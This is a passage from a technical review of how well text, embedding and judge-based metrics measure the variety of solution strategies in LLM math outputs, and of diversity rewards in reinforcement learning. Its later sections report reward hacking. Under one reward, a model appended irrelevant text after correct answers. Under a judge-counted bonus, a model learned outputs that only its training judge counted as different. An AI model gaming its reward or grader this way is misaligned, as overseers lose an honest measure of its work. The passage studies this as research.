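| Cosine between sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| People's diversity ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Embeddings did better than n-gram counts, and people's ratings did better than either. When Tevet and Berant varied the sampling temperature instead, n-gram counts had correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 with temperature, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for people's ratings. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes form.

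Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, ran a similar test on sentences that had to use a given list of words, such as "dog", "park" and "couple". They had GPT-4o rate the diversity of each set of sentences, then checked how often each metric ranked two sets in the same order. Average cosine similarity agreed with GPT-4o 72 to 80 percent of the time, depending on which model wrote the sentences. Self-BLEU agreed 48 to 53 percent of the time, which is about chance. But some of the sets consisted of nonsense or shuffled words. On well-formed sentences alone, Self-BLEU agreed 67 to 74 percent of the time and average cosine similarity 72 to 74 percent. Most of the advantage of average cosine similarity therefore came from garbled text, which is uncommon among correct solutions to mathematics problems.

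Tevet and Berant observe that it is almost impossible to vary content without varying form. Mathematical solutions are an exception, because two solutions can use different strategies in nearly the same words, as A1 and B do in the example of adding the numbers from 1 to 10.

### Shared scaffolding

Lee and colleagues first compared two metrics, the bigram Jaccard distance and the cosine distance between embeddings, with their human labels for 80 pairs of solutions. Both metrics put some same-strategy pairs far apart and some different-strategy pairs close together.

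They suspected shared scaffolding was one cause. To test this, they took the 20 problems the pairs came from and split them at the median share of common wording, 61 percent. Both metrics were substantially worse at separating same-strategy from different-strategy pairs on the problems above the median.

Each half contains only about ten problems and 40 pairs, so this comparison is rough. The halves may also differ in more than overlap. The annotators agreed much less often on geometry and counting problems than on algebra, so if the high-overlap half has more geometry and counting problems, noisier labels could explain part of the loss.

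Scaffolding would do little harm if it were identical in every solution. Suppose every solution has 100 word pairs, of which 80 are scaffolding common to all. Two solutions with the same strategy also share 10 of the other 20, and two with different strategies share none. The bigram distance is 0.18 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. The scaffolding makes both distances smaller, but the solutions with different strategies are still farther apart.

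When the amount of scaffolding varies, two solutions that use the same strategy can score as further apart than two that use different strategies. If one of the two same-strategy solutions skips the restated question and so loses 40 of its word pairs, the distance between them rises to 0.55, compared with 0.33 for different strategies. Deleting restated questions from all solutions before computing a metric would prevent this error, but differences in how fully solutions explain the common steps would remain.

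### Rewording

The second cause Lee and colleagues tested was paraphrase. They paraphrased each solution three times, at two levels, without changing its strategy. The first level changed only local wording and notation, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. The second also changed the presentation, for example by making a wordy explanation compact.

After only the first level of changes, same-strategy pairs were further apart on both metrics than the original different-strategy pairs. The second level added little, so most of the distortion came from small local changes. For example, if each symbol and "mx" count as tokens, the two versions of the line's equation have four and six bigrams and share only "+ b", so their bigram distance is 0.89.

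Lee and colleagues reworded only the same-strategy pairs in this comparison. Rewording the different-strategy pairs would presumably have made those less similar too, and the metrics might then have kept some ability to distinguish the two kinds of pair. The test therefore shows that rewording can change a metric as much as a change of strategy does. This matters most when one model varies its phrasing more than another, because it will look more diverse even if both use the same strategies.

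This problem seems less severe for everyday sentences. Zhang and colleagues replaced some sentences in sets of four with paraphrases of the others. For sentences written by GPT-4-turbo, the average cosine distance fell from 0.27 in the original sets to 0.18 in sets with one sentence, two paraphrases of it and one other sentence. One minus Self-BLEU fell from 0.80 to 0.63. Both decreases correctly reflected the loss of diversity. The original sentences described different scenes, so a paraphrase was much closer to its source than to the other sentences. Solutions to one mathematics problem resemble one another so much that a paraphrase may be no closer to its source than a solution with a different strategy is.

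### Ranking sets by their number of strategies

The largest test by Lee and colleagues used the base models Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 32B. Of 32 solutions per problem, the LLM judge grouped the correct ones by strategy. From these groups, Lee and colleagues built two sets of equal size, one covering exactly one more strategy than the other. A metric was right if it gave the higher diversity score to the set with more strategies. The ranking score is the share of 500 such comparisons per problem that the metric gets right, averaged over problems. Guessing would score 50 percent.

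For each of the three tiers of comparison, the table shows how the strategies divide in sets of four solutions, and how many problems had enough solutions for sets of four and of six. The three numbers in each cell are for Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 32B.

| Tier | Strategies compared | Solutions per strategy, sets of four | Problems, sets of four | Problems, sets of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
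| 1 | one against two | 4 against 2, 2 | 102, 178, 130 | 59, 131, 93 |
| 2 | two against three | 2, 2 against 2, 1, 1 | 92, 112, 96 | 35, 64, 47 |
| 3 | three against four | 2, 1, 1 against 1, 1, 1, 1 | 57, 58, 60 | 30, 43, 35 |

Lee and colleagues tested five metrics: bigram distance, Self-BLEU, average cosine distance, the share of distinct equations, and Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD), which compares summaries of the solutions' steps. All five performed well in the first tier. Their scores dropped substantially in the second and third tiers for all three models, and sets of six showed the same pattern. They conclude that the metrics can distinguish one strategy from several but are poor at detecting an additional strategy in a set that already has two or three.

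Part of that drop comes from averaging over pairs. A set of four solutions has six pairs. The number of pairs with different strategies rises from zero to four in the first tier, from four to five in the second, and from five to six in the third. A metric that averages over pairs would therefore change only a quarter as much in the upper two tiers as in the first, even if it responded to strategy equally well in all three.

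Suppose that a metric places a different-strategy pair further apart than a same-strategy pair 70 percent of the time. If its errors are normally distributed and independent across pairs, it would score about 80 percent in the first tier and 58 percent in the other two. The errors are not really independent, because pairs share solutions, but the calculation shows that the score can drop a lot without the metric losing its sensitivity to strategy.

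A score of 58 percent on single problems would be useful for comparing models over many problems. If one model used more strategies than the other on each of 150 problems, the metric would score it as more diverse on about 87 of them, compared with 75 by chance. This works only if the errors are random. If one model varies its wording more, the metric will score that model as more diverse on most problems, and adding problems will not help. The paraphrase test result is therefore more worrying for comparisons between models than the low scores in the upper tiers.

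Lee and colleagues repeated the ranking test after changing the encoder, and again on Qwen3-8B's solutions to OlympiadBench problems. The drop in the second and third tiers remained in both cases. They also reran the stages that depend on a judge, using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, and report that all their conclusions held. When GPT-5.2 and Claude swapped the roles of writing candidate plans and judging whether the plans differ, between 87 and 98 percent of the problems that passed the filter had several strategies, according to human labels.

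### Comparing one pair at a time

A good distance measure could have scored badly on sets of outputs if the pairwise distances were combined poorly. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested the three pairwise distances directly, measuring how often two outputs with different strategies were further apart than two outputs from the same problem that shared a strategy.

Cosine distance was the weakest metric for all three models, and bigram distance was the strongest for two of them. RPD did not beat bigram distance, although it takes much more compute. All three metrics scored in about the same range as in the first tier of the set test, and their scores varied widely from problem to problem.

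Lee and colleagues take this to mean that the distances cause the errors, not the averaging. That explains why the metrics make mistakes even in the first tier, but not why they do so much worse in the second, since the pairwise scores are no lower than the first-tier scores. Averaging is a plausible reason for the further drop.

The GPT-5.2 judge disagreed with the human labels on 15 percent of pairs, so no metric could be expected to score 100 percent on the pairwise test. If that error rate applies to both the judge's "same" and "different" labels, a metric that tracked the true strategies perfectly would score 85 percent.

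Other judges disagree to a similar extent. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 separately grouped the same summaries of attempts at 123 competition problems. Their adjusted Rand index, which compares two groupings pair by pair, averaged 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings. The summaries left out notation and writing style, so differences in wording can explain little of the disagreement.

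Ju and colleagues, who developed RPD, tested it differently. For each of 100 problems, each method picked the two solutions it rated most different, and an LLM judge decided whether they used different strategies. These are the percentages of pairs that the judge accepted.

| How the pair was chosen | Accepted | After correcting for judge errors |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27 | 2 |
| Cosine distance, whole solutions | 40 | 25 |
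| By a language model reading the summaries | 44 | 32 |
| Cosine distance, summaries | 48 | 39 |
| RPD | 53 | 48 |

The last column roughly corrects for the judge's errors. On 100 human-labelled pairs, the judge correctly classified 41 of the 50 different-strategy pairs as different, but it also classified 13 of the 50 same-strategy pairs as different. If it made errors at the same rates here, nearly all of the random pairs it classified as different used the same strategy. The correction widens the gap between RPD and whole-solution embeddings.

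However, the judge was Qwen3-14B, the model that also wrote the step summaries for RPD, and it was given those summaries along with the solutions, so a misleading summary could bias RPD and the judge in the same way. The five-point gap between RPD and summary embeddings is also small for 100 problems. Ju and colleagues did not include n-gram distance in this comparison, so their result is compatible with the finding that RPD is better than whole-text cosine but no better than counting shared word pairs.

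They also point out that whole-text cosine distances were bunched between 0.00 and 0.04 across 8,986 pairs, while RPD values were spread much more widely. A wider spread alone is no advantage, because multiplying every cosine distance by ten would spread the values out without changing which pairs are further apart.

### The encoder, the averaging or the threshold

Cosine distance did poorly in these tests, but the clusters Fu and colleagues built from embeddings agreed well with human labels. The two studies used different encoders and turned distances into a score in different ways, and only one of them fitted anything to labels.

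There is good reason to doubt that general-purpose encoders track differences in strategy well. *MathNet* (2026) tested whether encoders could find mathematically equivalent versions of a problem. The equivalent problem was seldom the closest match, though in several areas it was among the ten closest more than 80 percent of the time. The encoders tended to match problems that shared words such as "triangle" or "polynomial".

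Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026), in *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, embedded 992 handwritten thermodynamics exam solutions using nine embedding methods and five ways of transcribing the handwriting. Solutions with similar embeddings tended to have similar marks, but the relationship was modest throughout. Tests on synthetic data suggested that the embeddings group solutions by surface features instead of concepts, as novices do. Marks are only an indirect test of strategy, since two good solutions that use different methods can earn the same mark.

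An encoder that processes only the finished text may also miss information in the solving model's activations. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) clustered solutions to many problems in two ways, by the model's internal activations and by word counts weighted towards rare words. Of the word-count clusters, 82 percent contained a single topic, compared with 37 percent of the activation clusters. Two LLM judges found a coherent shared approach in 70 to 78 percent of the activation clusters from the MATH problems, compared with at most 6 percent of control groups. Activations might therefore be a better basis for a diversity metric, but these clusters span many problems, and telling apart solutions to the same problem is harder.

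Still, the encoder probably does not explain the difference between the two studies. Fu and colleagues also used a general-purpose encoder, and their training method produced 0.37 more clusters per problem than GRPO. The gap was 0.31 with a second encoder, e5-Mistral, and 0.34 when they compared only solutions of matching length. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness with all five encoders they tried.

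Counting clusters avoids the dilution that comes from averaging over pairs. In a set of four outputs, a third strategy changes only one of the six pairs, but it raises a correct cluster count from two to three. Clustering errors can still hide the third strategy or create a false one.

Fitting the threshold to labels sets the point at which a difference in embeddings counts as a difference in strategy. Without labels, that point would be arbitrary. Fitting cannot change the order of the distances, so it adds no information about which of two pairs is more alike.

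The clusters' precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.84 do not prove that they would do better on the tests of Lee and colleagues, because the equivalent ranking score depends on how many of the test pairs used the same strategy. Suppose a pair scores 1 if the algorithm separates its solutions and 0 if it groups them together, and ties count as half right. The pairwise ranking score would be 86 percent if half of the test pairs used the same strategy, but only 69 percent if 80 percent did. The studies also used different annotators and solutions. Testing the clusters of Fu and colleagues on the three tiers would settle the question, as would fitting a threshold to the distances that Lee and colleagues tested.

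### Testing a metric on your own outputs

The results above come from particular models and problems, so it is worth testing a metric on the outputs it will be used to compare. The pairwise test can be used for this, since it needs only labelled pairs of outputs.

1. Choose problems that have at least two workable strategies, sample about 32 outputs for each, and keep the correct ones.
2. Draw pairs of solutions to the same problem at random until each problem has at least two same-strategy and two different-strategy pairs. Two people should label each pair without seeing the metric's values. Report how often they agree.
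3. Compute the metric for every pair. Within each problem, compare every different-strategy pair with every same-strategy pair. The score is the share of comparisons in which the different-strategy pair is further apart, with ties counted as half.
4. Average the scores over problems, and resample whole problems to get a confidence interval.
5. Compare the result with 50 percent and with the score of a simple alternative, such as bigram distance or the difference in length between the two solutions.

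Suppose the cosine distances for one problem are 0.020 and 0.031 for the same-strategy pairs, and 0.027 and 0.035 for the different-strategy pairs. The different-strategy pair has the larger distance in three of the four comparisons, so the score is 0.75. Only the order of the distances affects the score, which makes the test suitable for metrics whose values are close together.

A small sample of problems gives only a rough estimate. If scores vary between problems with a standard deviation of 0.35, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 15 percentage points either side of the average with 20 problems, and about 7 points with 100. With four pairs per problem and two annotators, 100 problems require at least 800 judgements.

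An LLM judge can label more pairs, but it needs checking against the human labels. Presentation order can also affect its answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the second 87 percent of the time, even with the order shuffled. They then asked it to rate each set instead. A simple check for strategy labels is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count how often its answer changes.

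Having a language model reword one solution in every same-strategy pair, then repeating steps 3 to 5, makes the test more demanding. If the score falls below 50 percent, the metric responds more to wording than to strategy. Rewording one solution in every different-strategy pair as well shows whether the score recovers when both kinds of pair vary equally in wording.

The second is to group all the correct solutions to each problem and run the tiered test on sets of four. This matters if the models being compared already use two or more strategies on many problems, because a good score on the first tier is weak evidence of good scores on the others. Real differences between models can be smaller than one strategy per problem, as they were among the versions of Qwen2.5-3B that Lee and colleagues compared.

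Token entropy was not among the five metrics Lee and colleagues tested, and their test would need changes to work for it. Both sets in each comparison come from the same model and the same problem, so the model's next-token distribution is the same for both. Averaging the entropy along the solutions in each set would measure how predictable each solution is, not how the solutions differ.

A fairer test of token entropy compares two models, or two stages of training, on the same problems. For each problem, it measures the average token entropy of each model's correct outputs and estimates cov@N with the same N for both. The score is the share of problems, excluding ties in coverage, on which the model with higher entropy also covers more strategies. It helps to include some pairs of models with similar accuracy and output length, since both affect entropy. The existing evidence is thin. In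 the study of six RLVR algorithms by Yu and colleagues, the algorithm that reduced entropy to nearly zero also kept the fewest strategies, but one extreme case does not show that smaller differences in entropy track differences in strategy coverage.

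## What happens when a diversity metric becomes a training reward

RLVR narrows what a model writes, so several research groups have tried rewarding the model for variety as well as for right answers. Flaws in the metric matter more here than in an evaluation, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, and rewording a solution is much easier than finding a second one.

### A bonus for unusual correct outputs

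The simplest method adds the metric to each output's reward before GRPO compares the outputs in a group. DIVER, the method proposed in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, has two versions. In a group of G outputs, the textual version gives output i its average BLEU distance from the others:

TD_i = (1/(G − 1)) Σ (1 − BLEU(output i, output j)), summed over all j other than i.

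The equation version, ED_i, is the share of output i's equations that appear in no other output of the group. Writing d_i for either quantity, the reward becomes

r_i = 1 + λ min(d_i, σ) for a correct output, and r_i = 0 for a wrong one.

The researchers set λ to 0.1, lowering it as training went on, and σ to 0.65, which caps the bonus.

GRPO's scaling can make a bonus of at most 0.065 decisive, even beside a reward of 1. Suppose most correct outputs in a group are worded alike and earn a bonus of 0.03, while one unusual output earns the full 0.065. In a group with five ordinary correct outputs, the unusual one and two wrong ones, the ordinary outputs score +0.56, the unusual one +0.64 and the wrong ones −1.73, so the bonus makes little difference. Now suppose all eight are correct, seven ordinary and one unusual. Plain GRPO would give every output a score of 0, and the model would learn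 nothing from the group. With the bonus, the unusual output scores +2.65 and the others −0.38 each. A λ of 0.01 would produce the same scores, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. So as a model solves more of its training problems, the diversity bonus accounts for more of the updates, and flaws in the metric have more effect on training.

The bonus in the DIVER paper changes which policies are optimal, despite the paper's proof that it does not. The proof relies on a theorem that requires the bonus to be zero once an output is complete, and DIVER's is not. A model that always gives the same correct solution is optimal under the plain reward, but under DIVER's reward a model that varies its correct solutions earns more. In practice, restricting the bonus to correct outputs protects accuracy. When the researchers gave the bonus to all outputs, or only to wrong ones, test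 accuracy dropped severely and the outputs became very long. A length penalty stopped the growth but did not restore accuracy.

### A bonus for spread-out embeddings

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, reward a whole group at once. Their method, DQO, embeds k outputs to one prompt and puts the pairwise cosines in a k-by-k matrix L, with ones on the diagonal. It adds to the training objective

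α log det(L + I),

where α sets the strength of the bonus and I is the identity matrix. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues of L + I, and it grows as the embeddings point in more different directions. Without I, two identical outputs would make the determinant 0 and its logarithm minus infinity. Each output's own share of the credit is

α log [det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)],

where L₋ᵢ is the matrix without output i.

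This quantity can distinguish sets that have the same average cosine similarity. The paired set and the even set from the discussion of embeddings both have an average cosine of 0.6, but log det(L + I) is 2.12 for the paired set and 2.34 for the even one. Chen and colleagues trained a model to recommend a city to visit and sampled 100 answers under each reward. With plain GRPO, the model answered Tokyo 97 times. With average pairwise distance as the bonus, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the answers. With the determinant as the bonus, the model named 11 cities, and Budapest was the most common with 45 answers.

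Mathematics is harder, because the cosines between solutions are close to 1. If four solutions have pairwise cosines of 0.97 and α = 1, each gets a credit of 0.25, compared with 0.22 if all four were identical. An output unrelated to the other three would get 0.69. A model can therefore gain far more by going off topic than by solving the problem another way. Chen and colleagues saw this happen when they rewarded only the final answer: the model learned to write the correct answer first and then add random or irrelevant text. DIVER's safeguard would not have helped, since these outputs were correct. Chen and colleagues switched to a reward model, a separate network that scores the quality of the whole response, and they list the need for one as a limitation of DQO.

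Even with the reward model, the weight of the identity matrix affects both diversity and accuracy. On the GSM8K word problems with α = 2, reducing that weight from 1 to 0.1 raised one minus Self-BLEU from 0.21 to 0.58 but lowered single-attempt accuracy from 76.7 to 63.5 percent.

### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds β times an entropy to the objective, which rewards the model for spreading its probabilities over wrong outputs as well as right ones. It does not compare texts. Fu and colleagues calculate that if the bonus were on the entropy of whole outputs and training reached the exact optimum, each output o would have a probability proportional to exp(r(o)/β), where r(o) is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.1, each right output would be about 22,000 times as probable as each wrong one. But if there were a million wrong outputs for every right one, 98 percent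 of the samples would still be wrong. Real training stops far short of this optimum and uses small coefficients. In Fu and colleagues' own experiments, an ordinary entropy bonus did no harm, and the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model was 59.2 percent with it and 58.9 percent without it.

Their alternative, VEPO, adds β times the effective entropy, which counts only correct outputs. In the training update, each correct output o gets an extra push towards higher probability with weight

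β (−ln π(o) − 1),

and wrong outputs get none. Less probable correct outputs get a stronger push, which sounds like a way to protect rare strategies. The effect on strategy must be slight, though. For a solution of about 150 nats, using a strategy that the model picks 5 percent of the time instead of one it picks 95 percent of the time adds 2.9 nats, which raises the weight by 2 percent. Unusual wording can easily add more.

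Fu and colleagues also tested a version that gives every correct output the same extra weight, whatever its probability. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 58.9 percent with GRPO, 59.9 percent with the constant weight and 61.1 percent with VEPO, so nearly half of VEPO's gain came from giving correct outputs more weight. Dividing by output length, to remove the advantage of long solutions, left accuracy nearly unchanged at 61.2 percent.

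### What the methods gain

All three methods improve on their baselines when the user can sample several times, and two of them also improve the single attempt.

| Method and its baseline | Model and test | One attempt, baseline and method | Several attempts, baseline and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQO against GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 76.8%, 76.3% | 87.9%, 91.2% (10 attempts) |
| DIVER against GRPO with looser clipping | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six benchmarks | 40.7%, 43.1% | 67.6%, 70.5% (32 attempts) |
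| VEPO against GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, six benchmarks | 58.9%, 61.1% | 77.2%, 78.5% (32 attempts) |

("Looser clipping" means that a single update may raise a token's probability further than usual.)

DIVER also provides good evidence that varied outputs make better training material. The experiment drew twice as many outputs as it needed, then trained one model on the half that its metrics rated most diverse and another on the least diverse half. The first model scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on tests in other subjects. These gains don't necessarily come from differences in strategy. Different wordings of one correct idea might also help a model generalise, as extra phrasings do in other kinds of training.

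The original papers offer less evidence on whether the trained models are more diverse. In the DIVER comparison, GRPO with looser clipping was more diverse than DIVER on every measure, including textual diversity (0.81 against 0.70) and embedding similarity (0.84 against 0.88, where lower means more diverse), but it solved fewer problems within eight attempts. The diversity measures apparently covered wrong outputs too, which may explain the extra variety.

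Chen and colleagues found that DQO improved n-gram measures and a diversity rating by GPT-4o-mini. In a small study of 18 prompts, people also rated DQO's outputs as more diverse. Five of the prompts were math problems from GSM8K, where hardly any problem has three workable strategies. The result is convincing for stories and instructions, but it is very weak evidence about mathematical strategy.

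### Coverage of strategies after training

Lee and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models on the MATH training set for 100 steps, with plain GRPO, DQO and both versions of DIVER. They then used their LLM judge to count solution strategies on 150 problems that can be solved in several ways. These are the cov@16 values, the expected number of strategies among 16 correct solutions.

| Training | 3B model, main run | 3B model, three runs (mean ± standard deviation) | 7B model, one run |
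|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.71 ± 0.09 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.69 ± 0.14 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, textual | 1.52 | 1.61 ± 0.09 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.88 | 1.75 ± 0.12 | 1.57 |

Every trained model covers fewer strategies than the model it started from. Coverage cannot fall below 1, so when the 3B model dropped from 2.30 to 1.71 under GRPO, it lost nearly half of its coverage above that minimum.

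The repeated runs don't support the conclusion, which the main run alone might suggest, that DQO and the equation version of DIVER preserve slightly more diversity than GRPO. One standard deviation either side of the mean gives 1.62 to 1.80 for GRPO, 1.55 to 1.83 for DQO, 1.53 to 1.70 for textual DIVER and 1.63 to 1.88 for the equation version, and all four ranges overlap. On the 7B model, the three diversity methods are 0.19 to 0.25 below GRPO, about twice the run-to-run variation of the smaller model. They may be worse than GRPO there, but a single run isn't enough to be sure.

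Both versions of DIVER made the models more accurate. On OlympiadBench, the equation version solved 39.4 percent of problems in one attempt with the 7B model, compared with 37.1 for GRPO. DQO was less accurate than GRPO at both sizes. When Lee and colleagues doubled the training of the 3B model to 200 steps, coverage fell to 1.45 for GRPO and textual DIVER and to 1.59 for DQO. But DQO's single-attempt accuracy was 25.9 percent, about the same as after 100 steps, while GRPO's had reached 31.4. A model that has stopped learning also stops narrowing its outputs, so I would not count DQO's higher coverage as preserved diversity.

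### Where DIVER's extra variety came from

Textual DIVER did raise the metric it optimised. Between steps 25 and 100, the average BLEU distance between outputs went up while the number of strategies went down. Lee and colleagues explain this by splitting the metric into pairs that share a strategy and pairs that don't. Let a be the share of same-strategy pairs, and let d_same and d_diff be the average distances within the two kinds of pair. Then

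TD = a d_same + (1 − a) d_diff.

The change between two checkpoints has three parts, in which a bar marks the average over the two checkpoints and Δ the change:

ΔTD = ā Δd_same + (1 − ā) Δd_diff + Δa (d̄_same − d̄_diff).

A rise in the diversity score can come from extra variation within strategies, extra distance between strategies, or a change in how often two outputs share a strategy. Only the last responds directly to a wider mix of strategies.

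In an invented example, the share of same-strategy pairs rises from 0.6 to 0.7 between two checkpoints, their average distance rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and the average distance between different strategies rises from 0.60 to 0.64. The metric rises by 0.072, from 0.540 to 0.612. The greater distance within strategies adds 0.065, the greater distance between strategies adds 0.014, and the larger share of same-strategy pairs subtracts 0.007. Textual diversity has increased even though the model has become less diverse in strategy.

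In the real run, the first part accounted for 80.6 percent of the gain. If DIVER had made all pairs more different by the same amount, the first part's share would equal the share of same-strategy pairs, which could easily be 70 or 80 percent in a model that mostly repeats one strategy. The result therefore shows that new strategies contributed little to the gain, which the falling coverage supports, but it does not show that DIVER varies wording more within strategies than between them.

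The equation version behaved similarly. Lee and colleagues formed sets of four solutions, some using a single strategy and others containing two solutions from each of two strategies. Equation diversity rose sharply in the single-strategy sets and stayed fairly steady in the mixed ones. A model could earn this bonus just by rewriting the same calculations.

### Rewarding the number of strategies directly

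If the metrics reward the wrong thing, the natural fix is to reward varied strategies directly. Lee and colleagues tried this on the 3B model. During training, an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, acted as the judge and grouped the correct outputs for each problem by strategy. Each output in a group of size n received a bonus of 1/√n. One variant used 1/n instead, and another used a smoothed form of the square root.

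If six correct outputs fall into groups of five and one, the five common outputs each get a bonus of 0.45 and the rare one gets 1. Under the 1/n rule, the bonuses for a problem always add up to the number of groups, which is the number of strategies the judge counted. Under either rule, the total bonus rises whenever the judge splits a group, even if the split is unjustified.

They then measured coverage with the training judge and with GPT-5.2, which had played no part in training.

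| Training | cov@16, training judge | cov@16, independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Bonus 1/√n | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Smoothed 1/√n | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Bonus 1/n | 1.71 | 1.49 |

For the 1/√n bonus, coverage fell by 18 percent according to the training judge and by 38 percent according to the independent judge, GPT-5.2. All three variants ended with lower coverage than plain GRPO by GPT-5.2's count. GPT-5.2 counted more strategies than the training judge in the untrained model and the GRPO model, but fewer in every model trained on the training judge's reward. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to write outputs that only the training judge counted as different.

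The judge swap is good evidence of exploitation, but the exploitation was not very successful. Even with the training judge, two of the three variants scored about the same as GRPO or lower, and only the smoothed bonus did clearly better. The bonus seems to have changed how solutions were written but done little to slow the loss of strategies. The experiment also covered only one model size, and the training judge was the smaller and cheaper of the two. A stronger judge, or several judges in rotation, might be harder to exploit.

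A bonus also cannot reinforce a rare strategy that is missing from the group of eight outputs, however good the judge is.

### Why VEPO's result looks different

Fu and colleagues report the opposite outcome. On MATH500, with eight correct solutions per problem from each model, VEPO averaged 2.68 embedding clusters and GRPO averaged 2.31, a difference of 0.37 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.50).

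The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Lee and colleagues found that every method lost strategies relative to the untrained model. Fu and colleagues compared VEPO only with GRPO. Their results support the claim that VEPO preserves more diversity than GRPO, but their model may still have lost strategies relative to the untrained one.

The objective could explain part of the remaining difference. VEPO doesn't compare texts, so it doesn't directly reward the model for making its solutions differ from one another. It may slow the general narrowing of the distribution, which would also help preserve the variety of strategies. The starting models also differ. VEPO started from a model already trained to write long reasoning traces, whereas the Qwen2.5 models had only learned to continue text and may have had more diversity to lose in the first hundred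 steps.

The clustering may also exaggerate the gap between VEPO and GRPO. GRPO's 2.31 clusters come from eight solutions to ordinary competition problems. In the other study, GRPO's 7B model covered only 1.76 strategies with 16 solutions, on problems chosen because they have several. Unless the models are very different, the clustering makes finer distinctions than the judge does. It also separated 16 percent of the test pairs that people had labelled as the same strategy. If VEPO's solutions vary more in wording, more of them would be separated this way, and some of the 0.37 gap would reflect wording rather than strategy. The gap remained when the encoder was changed, so wording probably doesn't explain all of it.

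Run-to-run variation is a bigger worry, because the confidence interval comes from resampling problems and treats the two trained models as fixed. Fu and colleagues trained three pairs of models and found accuracy gains in all of them, but they report cluster counts for only one comparison. If cluster counts varied between runs as much as cov@16 did for the 3B model, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.20, and a gap of 0.37 would be two to three standard deviations. I think VEPO probably keeps more variety than GRPO, but the true difference may be smaller than 0.37 clusters.

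### What to ask of a claim of preserved diversity

A rise in the rewarded metric is evidence only that training worked, and a second metric of the same kind adds little evidence. The table shows which of four stronger kinds of evidence about diversity each study reports. The last column covers the comparison on Qwen2.5 models.

| Evidence about diversity | DQO | DIVER | VEPO | Qwen2.5 comparison |
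|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy labels checked against people | no | no | yes | yes |
| Equal numbers of correct outputs | no | no | yes | yes |
| Comparison with the untrained model | no | no | no | yes |
| Several training runs | no | no | no | yes, for the 3B model |

Accuracy should appear beside all of these, because a method can keep its strategies by learning little, as DQO did in the longer run.

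The human check should also use outputs from the trained models. Lee and colleagues validated GPT-5.2 only on solutions from base models, before any reward training. Their experiment with the training judge shows that agreement between two judges can break down once a model has trained against one of them. No model was trained against GPT-5.2, so this is less likely to affect it, but a model trained to vary its wording could still produce solutions that GPT-5.2 groups less accurately. Two people could label about a hundred pairs from each trained model, without knowing which method produced them, at little cost compared with the training.
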